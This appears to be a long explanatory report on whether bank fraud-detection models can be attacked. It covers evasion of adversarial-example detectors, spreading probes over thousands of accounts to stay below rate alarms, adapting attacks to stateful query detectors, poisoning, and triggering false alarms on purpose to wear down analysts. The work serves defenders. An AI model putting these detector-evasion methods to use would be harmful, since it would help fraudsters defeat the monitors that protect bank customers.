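The random-variation detector switches off parts of the network at random and checks whether the answer stays the same. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. In their first attempt, it still detected 60% of the crafted images, and they succeeded only after rewriting the attack. So even if a bank's monitor withstands one test attack, a rewritten attack may still defeat it.

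One detector worked on digit images only because genuine ones have a blank border and the attack had changed some of the border pixels. An attacker could leave those pixels alone, and on photographs the difference disappeared. Fraud teams run the same risk when they develop signatures on synthetic frauds, because a pattern may come from the program that generated the frauds rather than from anything a criminal would do.

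Carlini and Wagner also tried maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Liu and colleagues used successfully on windows of text requests. It could not distinguish 100 crafted images of digits from genuine ones, or even 10,000 crafted photographs. The results probably differ because requests meant to extract a model have visibly different content from normal ones, whereas the changes to these images were too small to see.

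The detector with an extra class also produced many false positives on photographs, where it had to flag 40% of the genuine images to catch 70% of the crafted ones. A 40% false-positive rate would give the invented bank 399,200 false alarms a day. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report the share of crafted inputs a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is still twice the bank's present rate.

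How much of this carries over to payments is uncertain, because an attacker there controls far fewer values. The third attacker, the closest to a criminal outside the bank, still fooled the extra-class detector on digits in 98% of cases. But that attacker trained a substitute model on data as plentiful and as good as the defender's, and Lunghi and colleagues doubt that a card thief can obtain such data.

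### Why detection may be nearly as hard as classification

Ten failures do not prove that the eleventh detector will fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a more general reason for doubt. In this work, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr proves that anyone who has a detector that withholds or corrects its answer for all changes up to a size ε can turn it into a classifier that gives the right answer for all changes up to ε/2. The construction is short:

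1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within a distance of ε/2 for one that it does not reject, and use the label it gives there. If there is none, guess.

For example, suppose that a €100 payment is fraudulent and that the detector is robust to changes of up to €20. It labels the €100 payment as fraud, and it either labels as fraud or rejects any version of the payment from €80 to €120. A thief changes the amount to €92, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches within €10 of that amount, from €82 to €102. It is certain to find an amount that the detector will label, because the range includes the original €100. That label must be "fraud", because the whole range lies between €80 and €120. The same reasoning covers any change of up to €10, half the detector's €20.

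Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so claims of an excellent detector deserve the same suspicion as claims of an excellent classifier. Tramèr worked out what classifier each of 14 published detectors would imply, and twelve implied one far better than any that existed. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on photographs against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to fool the detector.

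The proof requires a distance measure that gives the same result in both directions and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. The search in the second step may also take an infeasible amount of computing. The result is therefore a warning rather than proof that good detectors cannot exist, and the warning applies only if unlimited computing would not make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr cites evidence that the limit is data rather than computing power, but does not claim to have settled the matter.

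Payments meet these conditions poorly. An attacker can easily add a payment to a customer's history but cannot remove one, so the effort of turning one history into another depends on the direction. Lunghi and colleagues also point out that a card fraudster has no original input to alter and can choose the values of the controllable fields freely, in which case there is no small change to measure. More importantly, Tramèr studied detectors that examine the inputs themselves, as did Carlini and Wagner. Their results count against the second view, that evasion shows in the transaction, but do not cover a monitor that links requests from one device, or a complaint that arrives six weeks later. Attackers may get round those too, but showing that takes separate evidence.

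### Spending on limits instead of diagnosis

Sceptics conclude that a bank should spend first on robust models and loss limits. A loss limit caps what a thief can take even when the model is wrong. For example, a bank might let customers send no more than €500 in total to a new recipient during the first three days. That rule would have stopped every €2,500 payment in the experiments by Carminati and colleagues, and it would work equally well whether the thief had practised on a surrogate, searched for the boundary or poisoned the model. It would also delay some honest customers' payments, for instance when a builder wants a deposit.

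Adversarial training helped in the tests on Taobao and FraudBench, but Lunghi and colleagues warn that defences of this kind tend to reduce accuracy. If few attackers are trying to fool the model, the bank still has extra false alarms or misses more ordinary frauds all the time. At the invented bank, each percentage point of recall lost means 20 more missed frauds a day. If the bank underrates the threat, it stays exposed to the first effective attack. To decide how robust to make its model, the bank needs some idea of how often each attack occurs, and it can hardly get one without diagnosing at least some of its incidents.

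### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The main reply to the sceptics is that different attacks need different responses, so a bank has to act on some diagnosis even when it cannot be sure. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS records, suggests hindering an attacker who is building a surrogate by limiting queries, making outputs less informative and publishing less detail about the model. None of these measures would remove a false label. Throttling a merchant on suspicion of probing also turns away its honest customers.

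Lunghi and colleagues describe the cost of misjudging the threat but do not quantify it, so these figures are invented. The bank starts to miss an extra 100 frauds a day, at €200 each. Either criminals have learned to evade the model or somebody has poisoned its latest version. Retraining would fix evasion but not poisoning. If the model has been poisoned, the bank should go back to an older one, which misses 40 more frauds a day than a clean current model because it was not trained on the newest methods. The table shows the loss over a week, assuming each response takes effect at once.

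| Response | If the cause is evasion | If the cause is poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | €0 | €140,000 |
| Roll back | €196,000 | €56,000 |

If p is the probability that poisoning is the cause, then on average retraining costs €140,000 × p and rolling back costs €196,000 × (1 − p) + €56,000 × p. These costs are equal at p = 0.7, so the bank should roll back only if it thinks poisoning is more than 70% likely.

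Suppose the bank starts at 50% and then finds a batch of labels that changed with no complaint or verdict to explain them. If that raises the probability to 80%, rolling back costs €84,000 on average and retraining costs €112,000. The evidence is far from proof, but acting on it saves €28,000 a week. The rise in late disputes from the earlier example would have raised the probability only to 55%, and the bank would have retrained anyway. The sceptics are right about signatures that cannot change the bank's response, but an imperfect signature is worth paying for when it can.

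### How real attackers behave

The attacker in these arguments studies each defence and works around it. Practitioners doubt that such attackers are common. At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This prompted Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to look for evidence, which they report in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). Many published attacks depend on gradients, which show how a model's output would respond to a small change in each input. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

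They then obtained data from a security company's working phishing-website detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

Both searches could have missed a skilled attacker. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so it would not include a page crafted well enough to score as safe, just as the invented bank's alerts do not include its 600 missed frauds. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

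In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. This suggests that a skilled attacker who takes time to think may send a bank's classifier fewer queries than a hurried one, so a low query count does not indicate an amateur.

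Real systems also give attackers less information than most experiments do. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The filter's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused it. In another phishing case, which PromptRiskDB reproduces from ATLAS, the pages got past a model that compares their appearance with well-known brands, but other parts of the system caught them. Payments similarly pass through rules, analysts and later card blocks.

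Later papers disagree about what follows from this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the lack of evidence as a reason to avoid expensive defences against gradient attacks. It considers the most practical method to be blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker can do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Against a payment model, that would take many trials, either on a surrogate or on the bank's own model, where they would appear in the request logs. Research on fraud models still uses gradients. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), for instance, crafts transactions with full access to one model and tests whether they also fool a second model trained on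 the same dataset.

The best-documented use of a copied model against a commercial filter involved Proofpoint's Email Protection system. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the system gave each word in a message a numerical score and treated the message as spam if the total was too low. Researchers discovered that it left its scores in email headers. They sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter, which they used to work out how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. Vulners' *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public register of software flaws, covers versions up to September 2019.

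This case supports the sceptics' claim that probing, surrogate building and evasion can form one campaign against a commercial product. But PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes it as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, not as a crime. The attack also depended on detailed scores and on emails that cost almost nothing to send. A card thief usually sees only an approval or a refusal, and may lose a card with each refusal.

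Some of the real attacks that MITRE records were much simpler and needed no surrogate model or mathematics. One man applied for unemployment benefits in California with stolen identities. He photographed himself in wigs, obtained fake driving licences with the pictures and uploaded them with matching selfies to the identity-checking service ID.me, which let some of the claims proceed. In another case, Twitter users poisoned the chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, by repeatedly feeding it racist language.

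None of these cases is a documented criminal attack on a payment-fraud model. Stripe's figures on automated card testing are a vendor's claims and do not concern attacks on the model itself. The evidence that fraud models are vulnerable to evasion, extraction and poisoning comes from experiments. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that criminals have not tried, since Lunghi and colleagues note that confidentiality prevents much sharing of results in this field. An attack on a fraud model would also not fit fully in either of two MITRE catalogues, ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI, and the Fight Fraud Framework (listed in Cunningham, 2026), which covers fraudsters' tactics.

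Current evidence suggests that a bank should expect more people like the man with the wigs than like Carlini and Wagner. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences are worth having even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

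## Can a slow or distributed attacker stay below rate alarms?

Rate alarms, such as velocity counters, are among the defences that stop attackers with limited knowledge. They work only when the attacker sends many requests in a short time under one card, account, device or other identity. An attacker who can wait, or who has many identities, can avoid this pattern.

### Fifty thousand probes in a month

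Suppose an attacker wants 50,000 responses from the invented bank and spreads the probes evenly over 30 days and 5,000 accounts. Each account sends ten probes, one every three days. The bank receives about 1,667 probes a day, or 0.17% of its 1,000,000 daily transactions. Whether a counter reveals the campaign depends on what else the probes have in common. The normal figures in this table are also invented.

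| What the probes share | Counter | Normal figure | During the campaign | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Payments per account | 30 a month | 40 a month | No |
| Nothing | Payments at the whole bank | 1,000,000 a day | 1,001,667 a day | No |
| 2,000 merchants | Payments per merchant | 400 a day | 401 a day | No |
| One range of card numbers | Payments in that range | 5,000 a day | 6,667 a day | Probably |
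| One merchant | Payments at that merchant | 400 a day | 2,067 a day | Yes |
| 50 devices | Accounts per device | 1 or 2 a day | 33 a day | Yes |

The device counter works only if it counts accounts rather than requests. Each device sends about 33 requests a day, too few to exceed a limit meant for sudden bursts, but they come from 33 different customers' accounts. If the attacker uses a separate device for each account and spreads the payments over thousands of merchants, none of these counters will rise enough to notice.

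Ten probes per account may be enough for a complete boundary search, so the attacker could run a separate search on each of the 5,000 accounts.

The campaign is tiny compared with the bank's traffic but large compared with its usual 2,000 fraudulent payments a day. If the accounts are stolen, the probes that go through will cause a clear rise in complaints within weeks. If criminals opened the accounts themselves, there may be no victims to complain.

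### Honest traffic that sets off the same alarms

Rate alarms also fire when nobody is attacking. When concert tickets go on sale, a merchant that normally receives 400 payments a day may receive 2,000 in ten minutes, a sharper rise than any in the table. A fault that makes a shop's software resend every payment five times turns 300 payments into 1,800 nearly identical requests. When a streaming service charges 20,000 cards €9.99 each on the first of the month, the many small, equal charges and the run of declines from expired cards look like card testing. If a bank raises its limits to avoid these false alarms, a slow attacker can make more attempts without triggering an alarm.

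Detectors that look for similar requests have the same problem. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight, which compares fingerprints of all users' images, on a mix of requests from attacks on image classifiers, 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. With default settings, Blacklight's average false-positive rate was 31% on one dataset and 42% on the other, mostly because of the stills. Tuning it for overall accuracy eliminated the false positives, but it then caught only 67% and 54% of the attack requests.

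Better tuning may not remove this conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates that a general class of these detectors can achieve.

### When the attacker adapts to a stateful detector

A stateful detector can link similar requests even when they arrive slowly, if it still has the earlier ones in memory. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested whether attackers could get past four such detectors. Three protect image classifiers and the fourth protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The researchers used six published attacks, each with 100 inputs and a limit of 100,000 requests per input.

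They then adapted the attacks to the detectors. An attacker can infer from a rejection that the request was too similar to an earlier one, and make later requests different enough. The table covers the three detectors that reject requests and gives the range of success rates across the six attacks and all the datasets.

| Detector | Compares requests from | Original attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
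| Blacklight (images) | All users together | 0% | 38–100% |
| PIHA (images) | All users together | 0–39% | 46–100% |
| IIoT-SDA (malware) | One account at a time | 0–91% | 30–100% |

For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Most took fewer than 10,000 requests on average, but a few took more than 30,000. At commercial image services' prices, getting past the detector added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of one misclassified image.

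When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight more sensitive, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At the invented bank, that increase would raise false alarms from about 2,000 to about 9,000 a day.

The fourth detector, by Chen and colleagues, closes an account when it detects an attack. Feng and colleagues simply divided the original attacks among several accounts. The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed 2 to 21 accounts on average, rather than the hundreds or thousands that the original tests implied, partly because newer attacks need fewer requests. This detector cannot raise an alarm until an account has sent about 50 requests, so it could never detect the attacker at the invented bank if each of 5,000 accounts sent ten probes. The attacker could also send the same 50,000 probes through 1,000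 accounts.

An attacker would find it harder to adapt to a bank's monitor. A rejected image costs a fraction of a cent and shows that the detector has fired, whereas a refused payment could be due to the fraud model, a rule or a lack of funds. The bank can also send an alarm to an analyst without refusing the payment, so the attacker wouldn't learn of the alarm. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest closing the account only after a random number of further requests.

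### Newer detectors and short searches

More recent detectors resist the adapted attacks much better, at least on images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each request to the most similar earlier one, then examines the whole network of linked requests. The adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 0% and detection after an average of three requests.

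On one dataset, two of the adapted attacks succeeded against the detector by Li and colleagues 18% and 20% of the time because they sometimes needed no more than ten requests. A search for the highest amount that a bank will approve can be just as short, so a bank's detector could miss it too.

Lee and colleagues reduce the false alarms from camera stills with a different approach. Once their detector finds a run of similar requests, it uses the Ljung–Box test to check whether the model's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each request based on earlier responses, so the scores tend to move in a consistent direction, whereas scores for harmless stills should vary independently. The detector caught nearly all the attack requests, with average false-positive rates of 0% and 6% on the two datasets.

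This comes close to what a bank needs to tell a boundary search from repeated purchases. But the detector needs at least 15 similar requests, and each account in the example sends only ten. Honest customers' scores are also likely to be correlated over time, because payments made within the same week share many aggregated features. A bank would have to allow for that correlation before interpreting the test.

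Slow attackers also benefit when a detector keeps its records only briefly. The detector by Li and colleagues clears its records every 24 hours to save resources, and they acknowledge that long-running attacks may escape as a result. Blacklight's designers also planned a daily reset. Feng and colleagues report that the designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would take about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. That would deter most people, but at one step a day, a ten-step search on a payment would take only ten days.

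### Probes diluted in ordinary traffic

Most evaluations of extraction detectors assume that an honest account sends only honest requests and that a single account carries out the whole attack. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if attackers add harmless requests, slow down or divide the work among accounts. Their own test is applied to whole windows of traffic and does not require knowing who sent each request.

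When attack requests are rare, larger windows make attacks much easier to detect. In a further test on five pairs of attack and normal traffic, where attack requests made up 5% of each window, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with 100 requests per window to 74.4% with 1,500.

At the invented bank, a window of 1,500 payments would contain an average of 2.5 probes. That share is a thirtieth of the smallest in the study. A larger window would help in theory. The detector's statistic grows with the square of the attackers' share, while its random variation shrinks in proportion to window size. Detecting a share 30 times smaller therefore takes a window roughly 900 times larger, or 1.35 million payments, a little more than a day's traffic.

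In practice, legitimate traffic changes too much from day to day for this to work. A new shop with 1,667 customers a day could affect the statistic as much as the whole campaign, and payday would probably affect it far more.

Slow probing can also contaminate the sample of normal traffic the detector uses for comparison. When Liu and colleagues added 1% of attack requests to this sample, the detection rate for windows with 5% attack traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they added 5%, the rate fell to 0.3%, and 62.7% of the honest windows raised a false alarm. A bank that used last month's payments as its normal sample might include the early part of the same campaign. If the attacker kept a steady pace, this month's traffic would look much like last month's.

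Liu and colleagues used only the text of the requests, but a bank also knows each payment's time, device and recipient. It could use these to test smaller groups of payments in which probes would make up a larger share. If the bank has 20,000 payments a day to first-time recipients and all the probes are among them, the probes make up 8.3% of the group. The detector worked fairly well on text at such shares, but nobody has shown that it would on payments. The bank would also have to choose a suitable group before it knew what the attacker was doing.

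In one of the study's tests, attackers who chose requests that looked more like normal traffic reduced the detection rate from 84% to 70% at the lowest share, but the accuracy of their copy of the model also fell from 76% to 67%.

### The cost of a refusal

Whether an attacker can afford a distributed campaign depends on how much accounts cost and how long they last. Chen and colleagues assume that every new account has a practical cost, such as obtaining a valid credit card or phone number, and they measure security by the number of accounts the attacker loses. But Li and colleagues assume that switching between accounts costs almost nothing.

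Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the cost depends mainly on which requests the model flags. They express the attacker's total cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of requests, c₀ is the cost of sending one, Q_flagged is the number that the model flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged, such as the loss of an account. In their tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, the model flagged between 50% and 84% of the requests.

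Suppose the invented bank flags half of the 50,000 probes and blocks the account each time. The attacker would need 25,000 accounts instead of 5,000. Each account would last two probes on average, so 5,000 accounts would run out after about 10,000 probes. If an account costs €10 and a probe costs €0.05, the full campaign would cost €252,500, of which €250,000 would be for the blocked accounts.

Blocking an account after its first flagged payment would harm the bank's customers. Of the 6,390 payments the bank flags on a normal day, 4,990 are legitimate, and it would block those customers' accounts too. Waiting for a third flagged payment would spare many of them, but the attacker would then need only about 8,300 accounts.

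Flagged probes may also reveal a campaign that the request counters miss. At a bank with fixed thresholds, 833 extra flagged payments a day would raise alerts by 13%, whereas all the probes together would raise traffic by only 0.17%. A team that watched alerts by type of payment might notice the increase even sooner.

Attackers can reduce the number of flagged requests, usually by sending more requests that the model accepts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a redesigned attack on a commercial filter for sexual images. Flagged requests fell from 172 to 79, while total requests rose from 225 to 311. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Some other redesigned attacks needed hundreds of times as many requests as the originals, which would make sense only if accepted requests cost almost nothing.

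On social networks, accepted requests may well cost an attacker almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged request there costs the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one, since a user can upload 1,000 photographs without attracting attention. But a thousand payments from one bank account would attract attention, and each approved payment may appear on a victim's statement. However, an approved probe may pay for itself if the money goes to an account the attacker controls.

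An attacker can practise on a surrogate model without having requests flagged if the surrogate's training data come from somewhere other than the bank. If the surrogate has to be trained on the bank's own decisions, the data must include refused payments as well as approved ones. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the attacker then still has to make requests that get flagged, but they do not estimate how many.

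### A month without an alarm

Rate limits are worth having because they stop crude probing and make careful probing slower and more expensive. But the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against a slow, distributed campaign. Suppose a bank puts the chance of a crude probing campaign in any month at 10% and the chance of a slow, distributed one at 5%. Its counters detect 90% of crude campaigns but only 5% of distributed ones. After a month without an alarm, the chance that there was a crude campaign falls to about 1%, while the chance of a distributed one is still about 5%. The bank has even less reason to lower its estimate of evasion, because an attacker who rehearses on a surrogate model may never probe the bank's model at all.

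## What do false positives reveal?

A bank may notice that its fraud model is stopping more honest customers than usual, even when its request counts look normal. This rise in false positives may be a sign of an attack, but some attacks don't cause one and many harmless events do. The bank can spot the rise quickly because customers complain about a refused payment within minutes and analysts clear many false alerts the same day, whereas a missed fraud can take weeks to discover.

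### What each attack does to the error rates

The table shows one day at the invented bank under different conditions. The figures for poisoning and the ticket sale are only illustrations.

| Event | Fraud flagged | Fraud missed | False alarms | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,400 | 600 | 4,990 | 0.50% | 70.0% |
| Evasion: 200 extra frauds pass | 1,400 | 800 | 4,990 | 0.50% | 63.6% |
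| Poisoning to hide one type of fraud | 1,250 | 750 | 4,690 | 0.47% | 62.5% |
| Poisoning to disrupt the service | 1,400 | 600 | 9,980 | 1.00% | 70.0% |
| Probing: 833 blocked probes recorded as legitimate | 1,400 | 600 | 5,823 | 0.58% | 70.0% |
| Probing: the same probes recorded as fraud | 2,233 | 600 | 4,990 | 0.50% | 78.8% |
| A ticket sale | 1,400 | 600 | 5,800 | 0.58% | 70.0% |

Successful evasion adds missed frauds but does not affect honest customers' payments, so the false-positive rate stays the same. The rate can rise, however, at companies such as Ant International, which intervene on a fixed share of traffic. If lower scores push 200 frauds out of the top 6,390 payments, the next 200 payments take their places. Most of those will be honest, so false alarms would rise from 4,990 to almost 5,190.

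Teams also need to agree on what "false-positive rate" means. In computer security, it often means the share of alerts that are false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites analysts who put that share close to 99%. At the invented bank, it is 78.1%. If the model starts missing 200 frauds it used to catch, the share rises to 80.6%, even though the bank flags the same honest customers as before.

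Poisoning can raise or lower the false-positive rate. An attacker who wants fraud to pass trains the model to treat a certain kind of payment as harmless, and the model may then stop flagging honest payments of that kind too. In the table, this removes 300 false alarms. If the poisoning helps only a few recipients, the rate may not change noticeably.

An attacker who wants to disrupt the service tries to increase false positives. Chung and Mok studied such attacks on security systems that write their own detection signatures. In an "allergy attack", the attacker tricks the system into writing signatures that match legitimate traffic, which the system then blocks. Checking new signatures against a stored sample of normal traffic doesn't always prevent this. Chung and Mok devised two attacks that get past the check when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. A bank's reference set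 could also have gaps, such as having no payments to a shop that opened last week. A defence can also raise false positives, as did the imitation thefts that Paladini and colleagues added to the training data.

The effect of probing depends on how the bank records the blocked requests. The slow campaign in the previous section sent about 1,667 probes a day, and the bank flagged 833 of them. If the attackers own the accounts and confirm each payment as genuine, the bank counts 833 extra false alarms, a rise of 17%. If analysts record the blocked probes as fraud, apparent recall rises to 78.8% and the model seems to have improved. If the accounts turn out to be stolen, complaints about the probes that passed would later lower recall to about 61%.

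The ticket sale produces almost the same false-positive rate as the probing campaign, so the rate alone cannot tell them apart.

### Contaminated data and fewer false alarms

In one experiment, contaminated training data made a fraud detector miss far more attacks while its false-positive rate fell. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, built a detector that learns without fraud labels. The detector compares each account with those it deals with, on the theory that honest accounts come to resemble their partners and newly planted ones do not.

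The detector learns from a pool of accounts assumed to be legitimate because nobody has reported them for some time. Bayram and Cordy hold back part of this pool to set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the suspicion scores, which should flag about 5% of honest accounts. They tested the detector on two datasets:

- XBlock has 153,477 wallets for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, of which 1,127 carry a phishing label.
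- Reddit has 10,984 users of the discussion site, of whom 366 had received bans.

They then mixed known fraud into both the training and threshold-setting parts of the pool and rebuilt the detector from scratch. The "natural" level used each available fraudulent account once. These accounts made up 0.8% of the training pool on XBlock and 1.9% on Reddit. For the higher levels, they repeated fraudulent accounts until these made up 5% or 10% of the pool.

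The table shows the results for relation camouflage, an attack in which a fraudulent account links itself to the ten best-connected honest accounts.

| Fraud in the pool | XBlock: false positives | XBlock: attacks detected | Reddit: false positives | Reddit: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 80.5% | 4.0% | 65.5% |
| Natural level | 4.3% | 85.6% | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 68.2% | 4.6% | 70.0% |
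| 10% | 2.7% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 66.0% |

With 10% fraud in the XBlock pool, the detector missed about three times as many of these attacks as before, while false positives fell by two-fifths. A team that watched only false positives would have concluded that the new detector was better. The Reddit results don't show this pattern. Each test used about 200 attacking accounts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the fall from 80.5% to 39.0% is far too large to be chance.

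The XBlock result is probably explained by how the detector sets its threshold, which leaves 50 out of every 1,000 held-back accounts above it. If all 1,000 are honest, the false-positive rate is 5%. If 100 are fraudulent and 26 of them are among the 50, only 24 of the 900 honest accounts are above the threshold, a rate of 2.7%. The fraud has pushed the threshold up, so attackers with moderately suspicious scores now fall below it. On Reddit, the banned users may have scored no higher on this detector than anyone else, in which case they would not have moved the threshold.

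The damage was also limited to one attack. Even with 10% fraud in the pool, the detector still caught every instance of the other three attacks on XBlock and at least 92% on Reddit. Ten percent is also very high for a payment system. The 600 missed frauds at the invented bank make up only 0.06% of its unflagged payments, and the natural level of contamination did no clear harm in either dataset. Most fraud classifiers also learn from labels, so they may respond differently. The experiment still shows that a falling false-positive rate does not prove a model is healthy.

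### Base rates

False alarms outnumber real detections in many security systems because attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore what limits a detector's performance. For a payment, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is correct:

P(fraud | alert) = (f × recall) / (f × recall + (1 − f) × false-positive rate)

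where f is the share of payments that are fraudulent. For the invented bank, this gives the precision of about 22% calculated earlier. Raising recall to a perfect 100% would improve it only to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would improve it to 74%. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), this problem remains a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts receive more alerts than they can properly examine.

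The same reasoning applies to an alarm on the false-positive rate. Suppose two attacks a year raise the rate at the invented bank and the alarm catches both. If sales, software faults and new model releases set it off another 20 times, only 2 of its 22 alerts, or 9%, come from attacks. The bank would still have to find out whether each of those two attacks was probing or poisoning.

Ordinary variation in false positives can be very large. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report monthly results for a production model that scores e-commerce payments. They set the threshold each month to catch 80% of fraud by value. In April 2026, 61% of the money above the threshold was fraudulent, but in May only 19% was. For every dollar of fraud it caught, the model would have stopped about $0.63 of honest payments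 in April and $4.19 in May. Qu and colleagues, who work at eBay, attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud.

### Selective labels

The false-positive rate is an estimate, because a bank rarely finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Statisticians call this problem selective labels: an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, compares it to verification bias, a long-known problem in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to certain patients, the results can make a diagnostic method look more or less accurate than it is.

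Outcomes can be missing for a large share of payments. For February 2026, the training data that Qu and colleagues used included about 2.06 million approved payments with a known outcome and 3.91 million blocked payments without one. Public results can have the same gap. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests fraud detectors on 16,140 payments that an earlier system had allowed, so the results give no information about honest customers whom that system had turned away.

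Suppose the model at the invented bank blocks 1,000 of the 6,390 flagged payments outright, so no analyst reviews them, and 400 of these are legitimate. If the bank records all 1,000 as fraud, it counts 4,590 false alarms instead of 4,990. Its calculated false-positive rate of 0.46% is then too low, and its calculated recall of 75% is too high.

Labelling every flagged application as fraud can ruin a model over several rounds of retraining, even without an attack. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. In each round, the training data included every application that earlier models had flagged, labelled as fraud whether it was or not. The simulated team then set the threshold so that its own records showed a false-positive rate of 5%. By the last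 round, the records still showed 5%, but the real rate was about 30% for applicants who gave an older age and 15% for younger ones.

People can easily mistake this kind of deterioration for an attack. Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that performed much worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same method. The first model had been blocking payments for a year, so the second had to learn from the payments that were left. Manapat says that fraudsters do adapt, but that this did not explain such a large drop.

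### False alarms on purpose

Attackers may also cause false alarms deliberately, so that staff stop trusting the alarm or make it less sensitive. The best-known early example concerns Snort, a program that looks for known attack patterns in network traffic. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, wrote a tool that could imitate almost all of Snort's signatures with harmless traffic. They called the technique "squealing" and described several ways to exploit it, two of which matter most here:

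- In a noise-masked attack, a flood of false alarms hides a real one.
- In target conditioning, the attacker repeats an activity until the administrator has investigated it and marked it as a false positive. The attacker then uses the same activity for a real attack.

Patton and colleagues showed that they could trigger the alarms, but they did not test how administrators would respond. Later work considers similar attacks on newer systems. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) notes that attackers could hide their activity behind unrelated high-risk alerts. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that warn moderators about manipulated text. The attack triggers the detector while the classifier it protects still works correctly, so moderators who check find nothing wrong and may come to ignore the detector.

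There is good evidence that staff narrow noisy alarms and leave them that way. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alarm. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years, and exclusions lasted at least as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique.

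Many exclusions were also easy to abuse. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file's location or name by choosing the right filename. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran do not claim that attackers provoked the false alarms behind these exclusions, and they think most of the decisions to add them were sensible at the time.

Causing false alarms at a bank would take more effort than triggering Snort, because each one needs an account and a payment that somebody confirms as genuine. But attackers may need to affect only one type of payment. For example, the bank might normally raise 250 alerts a day on one type of transfer, 150 of them correct. If attackers cause another 500 false alarms a day, false alarms across the whole bank might rise by only 10%, but the share of correct alerts for that type of transfer falls from 60% to 20%, and staff will be under pressure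 to raise its threshold.

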